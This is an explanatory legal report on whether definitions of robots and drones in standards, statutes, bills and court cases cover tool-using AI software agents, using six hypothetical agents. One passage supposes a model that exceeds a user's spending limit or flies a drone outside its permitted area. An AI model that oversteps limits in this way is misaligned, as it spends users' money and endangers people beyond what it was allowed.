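# Do legal definitions of robots and autonomous machines cover AI software agents that use tools?

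## What is a tool-using agent, and why might a law about robots apply to it?

A tool-using agent is an AI system, usually built around a language model, that pursues a goal by calling tools such as a web browser, a payment service or a device controller. A person states what they want, and the system works through the steps, often without checking back. The people who wrote laws on robots, drones, automated vehicles and machinery mostly had in mind machines with arms, rotors or wheels. But many of those laws describe their subject by its function, which is to take in information, process it and act on the result. A program that reads a shop's web page, picks a product and pays for it does the same, at least loosely.

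A law on robots typically gives someone safety duties, which are obligations to prevent or limit harm, such as risk assessment, testing, human supervision or incident reporting. If the loose sense is enough for the buying program to count as a robot, its maker or user may owe those duties. If it is not enough, that law does not apply to the program, though others might.

### How such an agent works

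OpenAI sells a tool-using agent called Dots. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026, Fortune) describes it as a ChatGPT feature that browses the web, sends email and makes purchases, depending on which accounts the user lets it access. In December 2026, OpenAI extended it from subscribers paying $100 a month to those paying $20, and to users in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. OpenAI measures the agent's performance on chores such as booking classes, ordering groceries and unsubscribing from email lists.

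Parvez's *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (2026) notes that OpenAI's Dots and Meta's rival product, Muse, can access things such as emails, logins and calendar events. At launch, each Dot had its own computer in the cloud, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). OpenAI has since begun routing different tasks to different models, so what looks to the user like one agent may be several models used in turn.

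Most tool-using agents run on the same basic loop, which a grocery order can illustrate. Suppose a user asks an agent for a week's groceries by Saturday, for no more than $60.

1. Ordinary software around the model sends it a text containing the request, a list of the available tools with instructions for each, and a record of anything that has happened so far.
2. The model outputs more text. Some of this may be planning. One part follows a fixed format and amounts to a request: open this shop's page and search for oats.
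3. The surrounding software recognises the format and carries out the request. This is the tool call. The model itself has no connection to the shop.
4. The shop's page comes back as text or as a screenshot, and the software adds it to the record.
5. The model receives the longer record and outputs the next request, perhaps for another brand because the first has sold out, and eventually a request to pay. The loop stops when the model outputs a message that the job is finished, or when the software reaches a limit or a step that the user has to approve.

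In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, a compliance guide for companies, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) list five traits that distinguish agents from other AI systems, and each appears in this loop. An agent breaks a goal into sub-tasks, uses external tools, carries out intermediate steps without approval for each, changes something outside itself, and adjusts its plan to the results. They consider the tool call the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own. They also note that the EU's AI Act does not define an agent, though its definition of an AI system includes influence on "physical or virtual environments".

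The difference between steps 2 and 3 matters for any legal test that depends on whether something acts. The model only produces text, which a person could read and ignore. The software that holds the user's password and card details makes the purchase. Together they form a system that spends money. A lawyer therefore has to decide whether "the agent" means the model, the software or the whole system before deciding whether it acts.

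### What scholars mean by a robot, and what engineers mean by an agent

Legal scholars had a rough account of robots well before products like Dots existed. Ryan Calo (2015), in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, found some consensus that a robot is a mechanical object that gathers information about its surroundings, processes it and acts on those surroundings. Calo uses this sense-think-act account to distinguish robots from similar machines. A laptop with a camera senses and processes but, in Calo's view, does not act. A remote-control car can carry a camera and move, but its human operator does the processing. A robot does all three, to varying degrees. Sphero, a programmable toy ball, senses little more than its orientation, its distance from the player and whether someone is shaking it, while the PR2 research robot carries dozens of sensors.

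Calo had the most trouble with acting, because if a screen counts as a means of acting, it is hard to say how a robot differs from a smartphone. Yet screens and speakers do change their surroundings. Flashing lights have set off epileptic fits, and people sometimes act just by speaking, as when they agree to an oral contract. Calo's working answer is that a system acts to the extent that it directly changes its environment, and that merely providing information in an intelligible format does not count. A robot in the fullest sense has a body and can exert itself physically, but Calo allows for weaker cases. One imagined example is a room where a projected figure seems to walk about and talk to visitors. The program that runs the room has sensors, speakers and a line of credit, and can order takeout food. Calo writes that denying that this system acts upon the world would take "a somewhat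 arbitrary purism".

Without its projection and sensors, the room would be a program that orders dinner on credit, much like a buying agent. It is less clear that Calo's verdict would still apply, because the imagined system also fills a physical space and affects the people in it, and the example does not separate that from the ordering. Calo's wording also changes during the discussion. It starts with "mechanical objects", which excludes a program without a body, and ends with "artificial objects or systems", which arguably includes one.

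Other writers have the same difficulty. In *Policing Police Robots*, Elizabeth Joh accepts that the sense-think-act account might describe anything from a bot that shops online independently to a robot that lifts things for the elderly. But a few paragraphs later, Joh distinguishes robots from other uses of artificial intelligence because they turn analysis into physical action, which the shopping bot does not do. Gless and Whalen-Bridge, in their *Introduction* to a book on human–robot interaction, mention chatbots among their first examples of robots in daily life, but then describe the common understanding of a robot as "an automated machine" and, later, as a gadget.

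Neil Richards, a law professor, and William Smart, a roboticist, proposed a shorter definition of a robot as a "non-biological autonomous agent". Herbert Burkert, reviewing their essay for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, also quotes their longer version, in which a robot is a constructed system that displays "both physical and mental agency" without being alive. The short definition doesn't require a body, so it would fit a Dot quite well. The longer one requires physical agency, so a law that copied it might not cover a Dot.

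Computer science uses a broader definition of an agent. The standard university textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, treats anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators as an agent. A program senses when it receives file contents, network packets or keystrokes, and it acts when it writes files, sends packets or displays information. Calo, by contrast, does not count displaying information as acting. Under the textbook's definition, every step of the grocery order is an action, including the final message on the user's screen. That definition suits a general theory of intelligent programs, but in a statute it would cover almost all software.

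Engineers also use narrower notions of an agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), citing the same textbook, describes a technical AI agent as one that can plan and act independently, operates without step-by-step human control, and pursues goals with little human intervention. These properties exclude much ordinary software, but none of them requires a physical body.

### Six agents on one model

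This report uses six test cases to compare the laws. All six agents use the same language model and the loop described above, and they run on a company's servers, but they have different tools.

| Agent | What it senses | What it does through its tools | What moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form-filling agent | A web form and the user's documents | Enters answers and submits the form | Nothing |
| Buying agent | Shop pages, prices, the user's budget | Places orders and pays | A parcel, which other people carry |
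| Home-device agent | Room temperature, the state of locks and appliances | Sends commands to a heater, an oven and a front-door lock | Switches and bolts in the home |
| Robot-controlling agent | Camera images and joint positions from a robot arm | Sends movement commands to the arm | The arm |
| Drone-flying agent | Position, altitude, battery level, video | Sends waypoints or steering commands to the aircraft | The drone |
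| Car-driving agent | Camera images, speed, position on a map | Sends steering, speed and braking commands | The car and anyone in it |

A developer could turn the form-filling agent into the home-device agent by adding a few entries to the list of tools in step 1, without changing the model. Nannini and colleagues, writing about compliance, reach a similar view. They argue that most agents share one basic design, so an agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, the external actions it performs and whose rights those actions affect.

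The table is ordered roughly by amount of physical movement, from none to a great deal, and not by danger. A form-filling agent that withdraws someone's benefit claim may do more damage than a robot arm that drops a box.

### How a scope definition works

The scope definition is the part of a law that settles which things, persons or activities its duties apply to. It consists of elements, and a thing normally has to meet every one of them. Take an invented city ordinance:

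> The operator of a robot shall report any injury the robot causes within 24 hours. A robot is a mechanical device that senses its surroundings, processes what it senses and acts on those surroundings without continuous human control.

"Mechanical device" is a body requirement, an element that only a physical and usually moving thing can meet. The text then lists sensing, processing and acting, which makes it a sense-process-act definition, and its closing words set a minimum of autonomy. The operator has the duty to report. A lawyer checking whether this text covers the buying agent would stop at "mechanical device", because the agent is not a physical thing and would have to meet every element.

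If the ordinance said "system" instead of "mechanical device", it would probably cover the buying agent, but it would also cover a thermostat. It would then be over-inclusive, meaning that it covers things that do not pose the risk its drafters wanted to address. *You Might Be a Robot* (Casey and Lemley, 2020) warns of legal definitions that cover things their drafters never had in mind. The original wording is under-inclusive, because it leaves out things that do pose the risk. The home-device agent can switch on an oven in an empty kitchen and start a fire that injures a neighbour, but the agent is a program, not a mechanical device. A single definition can have both faults if it covers a harmless toy but not the agent with access to the oven.

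We can identify either fault only if we know what the definition is for. Jack Balkin (2015), in *The Path of Robotics Law*, a reply to Calo, argues that how we define a technology's central features depends on the definition's purpose. For example, an ordinance about injuries can leave out the buying agent with little effect, but one about unauthorised payments would have to include it.

### Where coverage turns

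In most cases, whether a law applies to one of the six agents depends on whether the action must be physical, whether software located away from the machine counts as part of it, how much autonomy the definition requires, and who bears the duty.

Calo tied robots to bodies because American courts moved early to limit liability for what software does to data and money, and those limits do not fit a machine that can break an arm. Hardly anyone thinks of suing when a word processor freezes and destroys a manuscript. Balkin accepts this history but argues that physical injury stands out to lawyers because judges had already restricted claims for purely economic loss. In his view, the deeper source of harm is that these systems are programmable and interact with their surroundings. His examples are hard to classify as physical or non-physical: algorithms that lock and unlock gates, algorithms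 that trade securities, and a smart home that sets the temperature and orders the groceries. A destabilised securities market can be a catastrophe even if no one is physically harmed.

This is a persuasive argument about what a law should cover, but it helps a judge much less with a statute that already contains the word "mechanical". Even the physical test has become harder to apply. In 2012, at the first We Robot conference, Smart observed that an iPhone is smarter than a Roomba vacuum cleaner but cannot affect the physical world, according to netwars' *we robot*. A phone can now unlock a front door if it runs an agent that controls home devices.

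The agents that control home devices, robots, drones and cars all raise the question of distance, because each acts physically through a machine that someone else made and that may be hundreds of miles from the model. In Vice's *the sheer difficulty of defining what a robot is*, the cognitive scientist Selmer Bringsjord counted an AI agent as a robot only if it senses and acts through physical parts and those parts are all joined together. Bringsjord found the cases that fail only the last condition among the most interesting. The drone-flying agent is arguably one of them, if a radio link does not count as a physical connection.

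A remote-control car, Calo's example, is not a robot under the sense-think-act definition, and neither is a drone that relies entirely on a human pilot, because a person does the thinking. An AI agent is not a robot in the full sense either, because it has no body. If the agent replaces the pilot, the agent and drone together meet the whole definition, although neither supplier has sold a robot. A law is more likely to cover this combination if it applies to the whole control system, meaning the software and hardware that determine how a machine moves, wherever they are, than if it applies to each product as it leaves the factory. Similar arrangements existed by 2015, when Calo noted that some robots already ran core functions over the internet.

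Robots, like software, vary in how autonomous they are. *Physical AI* (2026) describes an industrial arm that repeats a predetermined welding path. The arm is clearly a robot, but it has very little autonomy because engineers specified nearly all of its behaviour in advance. An arm that receives a desired outcome, chooses its own grasp and tries again when it fails has much more autonomy, even on similar hardware. A remotely controlled robot can also have some autonomy. According to Calo, NASA steers the Mars Rover, but the rover will not necessarily follow a suggestion that would take it over a cliff, and the pilots of some military drones only click on a map.

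A tool-using agent's degree of autonomy can change with a setting. Nannini and colleagues describe a range from agents that need confirmation for every action to agents that complete many steps alone. A user who approves each purchase on Monday and switches approvals off on Tuesday has the same product on both days, but under the invented ordinance the words "without continuous human control" might apply only on Tuesday. A drafter can avoid this by asking what the system can do unsupervised, but the law then also covers people who supervise it closely.

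The remaining question is who bears the duty. When a robot or AI system injures someone, Balkin writes, the person responsible could be the owner, the operator, the retailer, a designer of the hardware or operating system, or a programmer. A tool-using agent adds more candidates, because one company may supply the model and another may build the agent on top of it. EU law can give those two companies different obligations, as Nannini and colleagues explain.

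In law, an agent is someone with authority to act for another person, so calling software an "agent" does not settle its legal status. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) cautions that software does not become a legal agent by behaving like one. The article also describes a case in which Air Canada tried to avoid liability by suggesting that its website's chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The Canadian tribunal rejected the idea.

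So the duty has to fall on a human or a company, preferably one able to carry it out. This is difficult with the drone-flying agent, because the customer who typed "film my roof" may well be the operator of the aircraft but can't test the model. The company that could test it may never learn that anyone has connected it to a drone.

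## Do general definitions of "robot" require a physical body?

Nearly all general definitions of "robot" require a physical body. A program that only fills in forms or places orders does not meet their first element, which is that a robot is a mechanism, device or machine. But several definitions also count the software that controls the machine as part of the robot, so they cover some agents that have no body of their own.

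South Korea's is the only general definition below that is binding law. The others come from a voluntary standard, two requests by the European Parliament and three American bills, but they still matter because drafters borrow from them.

### ISO: an actuated mechanism

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy to perform locomotion, manipulation or positioning" in *Robotics — Vocabulary* (ISO 8373:2021), the vocabulary for its robotics standards.

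The ISO definition requires a physical body through the phrase "actuated mechanism". In the same vocabulary, an actuator converts electrical, hydraulic or other energy into motion, so a payment service is not an actuator, even though it can change a bank balance. The mechanism must also use its motion to travel, handle something or position something. An oven that heats up does none of these. The definition involves sensing only through the word "autonomy", which ISO explains as the ability to perform intended tasks from "current state and sensing, without human intervention". ISO sets no minimum degree of autonomy.

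So the buying agent is not a robot. The robot-controlling agent is harder to classify because, under a note to the definition, a robot includes its control system, meaning the hardware and software for monitoring and controlling its behaviour. The note does not limit where that software runs, so an agent on a distant server that controls a robot arm is arguably part of the robot.

ISO counts the means of teaching or programming an industrial robot, including any communications interface, as part of the robot. It expects a person, the "task programmer", to prepare the instructions for a particular job. An AI agent that controls a robot does that person's work, but ISO's vocabulary has no term for software in this role.

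When the agent isn't attached to a machine, its abilities come closest to what ISO calls "robotic technology", which is practical knowledge used in designing robots. ISO's examples are algorithms for perception, reasoning and planning.

ISO also classes an arm that a person operates remotely as a "robotic device", not a robot. If the owner lets a software agent operate the arm instead, a person no longer intervenes, and the arm seems to become a robot without any change to its hardware.

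ISO 8373 is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. The draft of the next edition, ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), keeps the core definition word for word. ISO lists the draft as under enquiry with its members and due to replace the 2021 text.

### South Korea: a device and its software

South Korea's *Intelligent Robots Development and Distribution Promotion Act* (2008) began as industrial policy and provides for five-year plans, industry statistics and "robotlands" (sites for exhibiting and using robots). In the English text as amended to January 2016, an intelligent robot is a "mechanical device" that senses its surroundings for itself, judges the situation and "moves voluntarily". This sense-process-act definition requires a physical body and does not mention software.

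*A Review on the Concept of "Robot" as a Legal Term* (2022), a Korean law article, quotes a later version of the definition that adds, in parentheses, "including software required for operating the mechanical device". The most natural reading is that this counts the software as part of the device and does not create a separate category of robots without bodies. Under that reading, the definition does not cover a form-filling agent, because the agent operates no mechanical device.

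The word "required" could exclude more software than its drafters intended. Many robot arms come with the maker's controller, which keeps the joints steady and can run fixed routines. If an owner adds a language-model agent to choose what the arm picks up, the arm could still operate without it, so a developer could argue that the agent is optional and not part of the robot. The counterargument is that the arm can't perceive and judge for itself without the agent, so it is an *intelligent* robot only with the agent. The second argument seems better, at least for an arm that would otherwise repeat one path.

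The article itself argues against the word "intelligent" on the grounds that it is hard to understand and likely to narrow the law's coverage for no good reason. It proposes a more technical concept of a robot, illustrated by a list of examples.

While the Act mainly provided support, a narrow definition mostly meant that some firms did not receive it. That changed in May 2023, when the National Assembly added safety duties for robots that move about outdoors. According to Digital Policy Alert's summary of the adopted bill (2023), the minister can assess and certify these robots, and operators need insurance against harm the robots cause. The robots may now use pavements but must follow the traffic rules for pedestrians. The Korea Times (2023) reported a fine of 30,000 won (about $23) for operators whose robots jaywalk.

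The new duties cover only outdoor mobile robots, so they would not apply to the owner of a robot arm on a workbench. A delivery robot running on the same model would need certification, and the parenthesis about software gives an inspector a reason to examine its program as well as its hardware.

### The European Parliament: from "physical support" to the "physical world"

In February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on civil law rules for robotics. The resolution asked the European Commission to propose common definitions and listed the characteristics of a "smart robot". Such a robot gains autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data with its environment, adapts its behaviour to that environment, and is not alive in the biological sense. Learning from experience is optional. The robot must also have "at least a minor physical support".

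The buying agent arguably meets every element except the last, a minor physical support. It exchanges data with shops and changes its plan when a product sells out. Whether it meets the last element depends on what "minor physical support" means. Every program runs on some computer, so if a rented server is enough, the element excludes nothing. Parliament presumably meant a body that belongs to the robot, but the wording leaves unclear how much of a body is required. A speaker that takes spoken grocery orders might qualify, even though the same agent in a browser would not.

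In October 2020 Parliament adopted another resolution, on the ethics of artificial intelligence and robotics, and attached a draft regulation that it wanted the Commission to propose. The draft defines "robotics" as technologies that enable automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multi-purpose machines to perform "actions in the physical world" that humans traditionally performed or initiated. This description of the machines closely resembles ISO's definition of an industrial robot, but Parliament's definition covers the technologies that enable the machine to act, including a program that steers a robot's arm.

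The buying agent is also outside this definition, because a purchase on a website is not an action in the physical world in any ordinary sense. This exclusion mattered little in the 2020 text, which covered software-only artificial intelligence under a separate heading. Parliament could therefore limit robotics to physical machines without leaving software out of the text.

Neither resolution binds anyone. Parliament can ask the Commission to propose a law, but it can't enact one alone.

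### Three American bills, and the trouble with legs

Three recent bills in the US Congress go beyond requiring a body and specify its shape or how it moves. All three concern national security, chiefly the fear that robots from China and other rival states will collect data or allow remote access, and none creates a general safety duty.

The Senate's *Humanoid ROBOT Act of 2025*, which Senators Bill Cassidy and Chris Coons introduced, would stop federal agencies from buying humanoid robots that covered foreign entities design or make. Contractors could not use them on federal contracts either. A humanoid robot is an autonomous or semi-autonomous machine that meets four tests:

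- It uses integrated artificial intelligence systems.
- Its body simulates the human form, with a head, torso, arms and legs, or otherwise "resembles a human silhouette".
- It can perform tasks associated with human activities.
- It can communicate interactively, using language processing to understand spoken or written commands.

A tool-using agent could supply the first and last of these. A humanoid sold without language software would lack the last one but might gain it once the buyer connected an agent.

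The second test causes more problems. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Nobody Knows What a Robot Is* (2026) gives the example of robots with two arms on a wheeled base, such as Unitree's G1-D. Courts would have to decide whether they resemble a human silhouette, even though they can leak data or let in an outsider as easily as a robot with legs.

The House's *GUARD Act of 2026* is a bill about placing certain foreign robots on the Federal Communications Commission's list of communications equipment that poses a security risk. It covers robots that move over the ground on "2 or 4 articulated limbs". This excludes the wheeled two-armed robot and, as the foundation notes, any robot with six legs. An amendment text of 16 June 2026 widens the definition to "1 or more articulated limbs, or a combination of articulated limbs and wheels". This would cover six-legged robots, but not a robot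 that moves on wheels alone, even if it has a camera and a microphone.

The GUARD Act is also the only one of the three bills found that names software separately. The House text of late May 2026 covers a humanoid or four-legged robot "or software designed to control such robot", if a covered foreign entity provides it as communications equipment or a service. A control program could come under the bill even if its maker doesn't sell robots. A general-purpose language model is not designed to control robots, so an agent that a company builds on one and sells to control them would be covered more easily than the model itself.

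The Senate's *American Security Robotics Act of 2026*, which has a companion bill in the House, mostly avoids defining robots by their shape. It would bar federal agencies from buying or operating certain foreign "unmanned ground vehicle systems", and Senator Tom Cotton's office lists humanoid robots among them. Robots with wheels, two legs or six legs should all qualify. ChatAI's *The American Security Robotics Act* reports that the definition also covers the payload and external control devices. That plainly includes a handset, but it is doubtful that it includes a program on a rented server, since "device" suggests hardware.

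None of these bills has become law, as far as the record shows. As of June 2026, the trackers Congress Docket and WTFVote showed no action on the Humanoid ROBOT Act or the Senate version of the American Security Robotics Act after referral to committee. The GUARD Act has moved further. It had a House subcommittee hearing in July 2026, where Michael Robbins (2026), head of a trade association for uncrewed vehicles, testified in its favour. The House then passed an annual defence bill that included part of it. According to the House Select Committee on China, that part requires the Pentagon to begin determining whether Chinese robots should be banned nationwide. Chen writes in the *South China Morning Post* that section 163 of the defence bill would bar the Pentagon from buying, leasing or operating covered humanoid systems. A House-passed bill still needs the Senate's agreement and the president's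 signature.

The foundation, which offers its own model definitions, suspects that legislators use shape as a stand-in for autonomy because ISO gives them little guidance on measuring autonomy. That is plausible, but the concerns stated in the bills are mostly about who made the robot and where its data goes, and a robot's shape is poor evidence of either.

### The six agents under these definitions

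The table shows how the wording alone applies to each agent together with whatever it controls. "Yes" means the combination is a robot, or falls under "robotics" in the 2020 text. The American bills would also require the maker to be foreign and of the kind they target.

| Agent | ISO 8373 | Korean Act | Parliament, 2017 | Parliament, 2020 | US bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form-filling | No | No | No, unless a server is "physical support" | No | No |
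| Buying | No | No | No, unless a server is "physical support" | No | No |
| Home-device | Doubtful; only the lock positions anything | Doubtful; the appliances barely move | Arguable | Doubtful; an oven is not multi-purpose | No |
| Robot-controlling | Yes | Yes, if the agent or arm perceives and judges | Yes | Yes | No for a fixed arm; possible on a moving base |
| Drone-flying | Yes | Yes, on the same condition | Yes | Probably | No; the bills concern ground robots |
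| Car-driving | Yes | Yes, on the same condition | Yes | Probably | Perhaps, as an unmanned ground vehicle |

Whether an agent counts as part of a robot depends on how the definition links the software to the machine. ISO includes software that allows someone to control the machine, the Korean Act includes software required to operate it, and the GUARD Act includes software designed to control it. An optional agent built on a general-purpose model fits ISO's wording best. Counting as part of the robot does not by itself make the agent's developer responsible for anything. It may only mean that the company selling or operating the machine is also responsible for the software.

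The home-device agent is hard to classify because it can have physical effects, such as heating an oven or unlocking a front door, but the devices it controls hardly resemble robots.

### What American courts did with the word

Courts have to decide what a robot is when a statute does not. In *Robots in American Law*, Calo (2016) examined half a century of cases and wrote up nine. Several depended on whether a robot counts as something else that a statute mentions, such as an "animate" object or a performer.

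In 1958 the US Customs Court had to classify a toy listed on its importers' invoice as a "Mechanical Walking Robot". The customs collector had charged a duty of 50 percent, the rate for toys with a spring mechanism. The importers wanted 35 percent, the rate for metal toys that were figures of "animate objects". Both sides agreed that the toy was mostly metal and had a spring, so the court only had to decide whether it represented something animate.

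In *Marx v. United States*, Chief Judge Oliver described a toy with a wire coil across the top, painted electrical parts on the front and a metal claw on each side. It walked when wound with a key. The importers' lawyer argued that a robot is a synthetic man, and that the toy therefore imitated an animate thing.

The court consulted two dictionaries. Webster's described a robot as an automatic apparatus or device that does what people ordinarily do, or that works with what looks like almost human intelligence. Neither dictionary suggested that a robot was alive. The court concluded that a robot is "a mechanical device or apparatus, a mere automaton", and the importers paid the higher rate.

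The court needed to decide only that robots are not alive, and no one had disputed that they are mechanical. Judge Maletz still quoted the sentence in 1971, in *Lewis Galoob Co. v. United States*, when classifying a toy astronaut with a human face painted inside its head. The importer lost again, partly because the toy's chest opened to fire guns, which no living being's chest does.

These cases would give a software company's lawyer only weak support for arguing that "robot" ordinarily means a machine. Both concerned import duties on tin toys, and the Webster's definition the court relied on emphasizes apparent intelligence as much as apparatus.

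A Maryland case was decided on autonomy instead. The state wanted to tax restaurants where life-size mechanical puppets put on a show, and the tax depended on whether there was a "performance". In *Comptroller of Treasury v. Family Entertainment Centers of Essex, Inc.*, Judge Weant (1987) held that there was none. He reasoned that a pre-programmed robot has no skill and leaves no room for spontaneous human error, so the puppets were closer to a jukebox. If a language model improvised the songs, the reasoning about pre-programming would be weaker, but the result would not obviously change, because the court also looked for human skill.

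According to the University of Miami School of Law's summary of the project, Calo finds a common assumption in such cases that a robot can act only as exactly directed. A judge who assumes this may accept that an agent's machine is a robot but still not understand why the agent makes the machine harder to predict.

### Should the law insist on a body?

The main argument for a body requirement is that physical injury is a separate kind of risk. In an earlier article on cyberlaw, Calo describes robotics as combining the easy spread of data with the capacity to do physical harm. In a 2016 talk that the Strauss Center summarised, he suggested that courts, which have limited the liability for lost data, may judge differently when a case concerns "bones, not bits".

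There is also a practical argument for requiring a body. If a law's duties consist mainly of physical tests, the requirement excludes software that those tests could not apply to. An inspector can measure how fast a delivery robot moves and how quickly it stops, but cannot run either test on a program that orders oats.

Balkin does not separate robots sharply from AI agents and expects the boundary to blur, partly because people keep finding new uses for a technology, so a definition based on today's uses goes out of date. Thirty years before Balkin wrote, people might have considered calls away from home essential to a mobile phone, but by 2015 calls were a small part of what phones did. Balkin also thinks "embodiment" misdescribes the danger, which is that nobody can fully predict what a programmed system will do, with or without a body. A laptop has a body and can break a toe if someone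 drops it, but that risk does not require robot law.

The 2020 resolution similarly put robotics and bodiless AI under one set of proposed rules. The six agents also support Balkin's view, since they share a model and differ only in their tools. If the model tends to exceed a user's spending limit, it may also fly a drone outside its permitted area, and a law that applies only once the model controls a drone will address that fault late.

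Still, Balkin's argument does not show that every robot law should cover every agent. Whether a law should cover software agents depends on what it requires people to do. Rules on braking or safe distances only make sense for moving machines, so a body requirement excludes little that they should cover. Duties to keep logs, supervise the system or report incidents make just as much sense for software, so limiting them to machines with bodies needs some other justification.

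Even a law concerned only with physical injury can exclude dangerous systems if it requires a body. The home-device agent, for example, can start a fire without arms or wheels. Such a law would do better to define the systems it covers by whether they can cause physical effects.

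## Does drone law cover a software agent that flies an aircraft?

Drone law applies whether a person or a program flies the aircraft, and the agent is probably part of the system the law regulates. But neither the United States nor the European Union accepts a program as the pilot. The legal duties stay with people and companies, and an owner who hands the controls to an agent can break the law just by leaving no qualified person in charge.

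Both jurisdictions define the aircraft and, separately, a larger system that includes whatever controls the aircraft remotely. The agent cannot be the aircraft, so its legal position depends on how that larger system is defined and on the rules about pilots.

### How small a thing can be an aircraft?

US federal law defines an aircraft as "any contrivance invented, used, or designed to navigate, or fly in, the air". A program does not fly in the air, so the definition covers only physical objects, but it places few limits on what those objects can be. Two disputes with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested how broadly it applies.

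In 2011 Raphael Pirker flew a powered foam glider with a camera around the University of Virginia to make a promotional video. The FAA sought a $10,000 penalty for careless or reckless flying. In March 2014 an administrative law judge dismissed the case, *Huerta v. Pirker*, partly because the FAA's reading of "aircraft" would include paper planes and balsa-wood toys. The National Transportation Safety Board reversed that decision in November, holding that the definitions of "aircraft" were broad as written and made no exception for small or unmanned craft. Pirker later settled for $1,100 without admitting wrongdoing.

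In 2015 the FAA began requiring owners of small drones, including recreational models, to register. John Taylor, a hobbyist, sued, and in *Taylor v. Huerta* (2017) a federal appeals court struck down the requirement for model aircraft because a 2012 statute barred the FAA from making new rules about them. That statute described a model aircraft as a kind of unmanned aircraft, so Taylor won because models were exempt, not because they fell outside the meaning of "aircraft". Congress restored the registration requirement within months.

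Neither case depended on who or what was steering. An agent's developer would therefore fail if they argued that a two-pound camera drone is too small to be an aircraft, or that it stops being one when software flies it.

### Is the agent part of the American "unmanned aircraft system"?

Section 44801 of title 49 of the U.S. Code (2023) defines an unmanned aircraft as one operated "without the possibility of direct human intervention from within or on the aircraft". The definition requires only that nobody on board can take over. It sets no minimum level of autonomy and does not mention sensing or processing, so it is not a sense-process-act definition. A drone therefore remains an unmanned aircraft when software replaces its human operator, whereas the same change would alter a remotely operated arm's classification under ISO's vocabulary.

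An unmanned aircraft *system* is the aircraft plus its "associated elements", which include communication links and "the components that control the unmanned aircraft". The elements must be "required for the operator to operate safely and efficiently" in the national airspace. Congress amended the section in 2024, but both definitions remain in the U.S. Code.

The statute does not name software, but the FAA's practice suggests that software on a distant server can qualify as an associated element. *Safety Assurance of Ground-Based Associated Elements of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2022), a paper the United States presented to ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, describes associated elements as those neither airborne nor fixed to the aircraft and gives fleet-management software as an example. It also lists cloud computing among the features of drone designs that older aviation rules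 did not anticipate.

The word "required" is harder to apply, as it is in South Korea's robot law. Suppose a homeowner's drone came with a handheld controller and an onboard autopilot, and the homeowner adds an agent that sends it waypoints. The agent is required on this flight because it alone chooses the route and the flight's safety depends on its choices, although its developer could argue that the drone flies well without it.

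A footnote in an FAA (2021) drone rule slightly supports the broader reading. In it, the FAA describes the system as the aircraft and "any communication links and components that control" it, without the word "required", and acknowledges that different manufacturers may make the parts. A footnote explaining vocabulary can't override the statute, but the broader reading also fits the definition's purpose better. An agent that sends flight commands is probably an associated element.

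The FAA does not necessarily inspect the software agent, because when it certifies a drone design, it now certifies only the aircraft and deals with the associated elements through limits on the operation. According to the ICAO paper, the agency had tried including those elements in the certified design, but one piece of fleet software may serve many drones, so every change to it could mean updating the maintenance records of all of them. The applicant must still specify anything about the associated elements that could affect airworthiness. The FAA (2024) used the same division for Wing's Hummingbird, a drone of about 15 pounds, which it described as a fixed-wing airplane together with the links and components that control it.

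The ICAO paper compares this approach to aviation fuel, which regulators approve by writing a fuel specification into the aircraft's operating limits. The comparison works well for a radio link but less well for a language model, because there is no agreed specification that a model supplier can promise to meet, and the supplier may replace the model between flights.

### The European definitions name software

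EU law is more explicit. Article 3 of Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, the basic aviation law, defines an unmanned aircraft as one "operating or designed to operate autonomously or to be piloted remotely" without a pilot on board. It defines equipment to control such an aircraft remotely as any "instrument, equipment, mechanism, apparatus, appurtenance, software or accessory" that is necessary for safe operation and is neither part of the aircraft nor carried on it. Regulation (EU) 2019/947, which governs drone flights, calls the aircraft and this equipment together an "unmanned aircraft system".

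The agent is software that controls the aircraft remotely and does not run on board. Only the word "necessary" is open to dispute, in the same way as "required" in the American statute. The basic regulation also sets safety requirements for the design and production of remote-control equipment, so in principle EU aviation law can apply to the agent's developer as well as to the person flying. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), future aviation rules on AI safety components must also take the AI Act's requirements into account.

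### Why the agent cannot be the pilot

Most small commercial drones in the United States fly under Part 107 of the FAA's regulations. Every such flight needs a remote pilot in command, who is directly responsible for it and has final authority over it. The pilot must ensure that the flight follows the rules and, according to a National Academies glossary, "must have the ability to direct" the aircraft to do so. The pilot also needs an FAA certificate, which requires being at least 16, understanding English, being physically and mentally fit to fly, and passing a knowledge test. A language model might well pass the test, but it has no age, and the requirements are plainly written for humans.

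The equipment definitions rest on the same assumption. The eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, defines a control station as "an interface used by the remote pilot" to control the flight path. An agent that reads the drone's position and sends steering commands does what the pilot does at that interface. But if a certificated pilot types instructions to the agent, the chat window itself resembles a control station.

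Part 107 does not forbid automation. The FAA's guidance allows a pilot to load a flight plan and let the aircraft follow it, provided the pilot can still change the route or altitude or order an immediate landing. The pilot may do this by giving commands to the automation, without holding a joystick. So a certificated pilot may let an agent fly the aircraft if the pilot keeps that control.

A pilot who can intervene only by sending the agent a message, such as an instruction to stop, arguably lacks the ability to direct the aircraft. A tool-using agent does not act on a new instruction until the model produces its next output, and the model may misread the instruction. A separate controller that overrides the agent would remove the doubt.

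According to *Beyond Line of Sight*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, Part 107 also requires in practice that a pilot or a chain of observers keep the drone in view throughout the flight, unless the FAA grants a waiver. Without a waiver, a pilot may command only one drone at a time, though a software agent could manage ten.

EU law defines a remote pilot as a "natural person", so a software agent cannot be one. The remote pilot either works the flight controls or, when the drone flies automatically, monitors its course and remains able to change it. An autonomous operation is one in which the drone operates "without the remote pilot being able to intervene".

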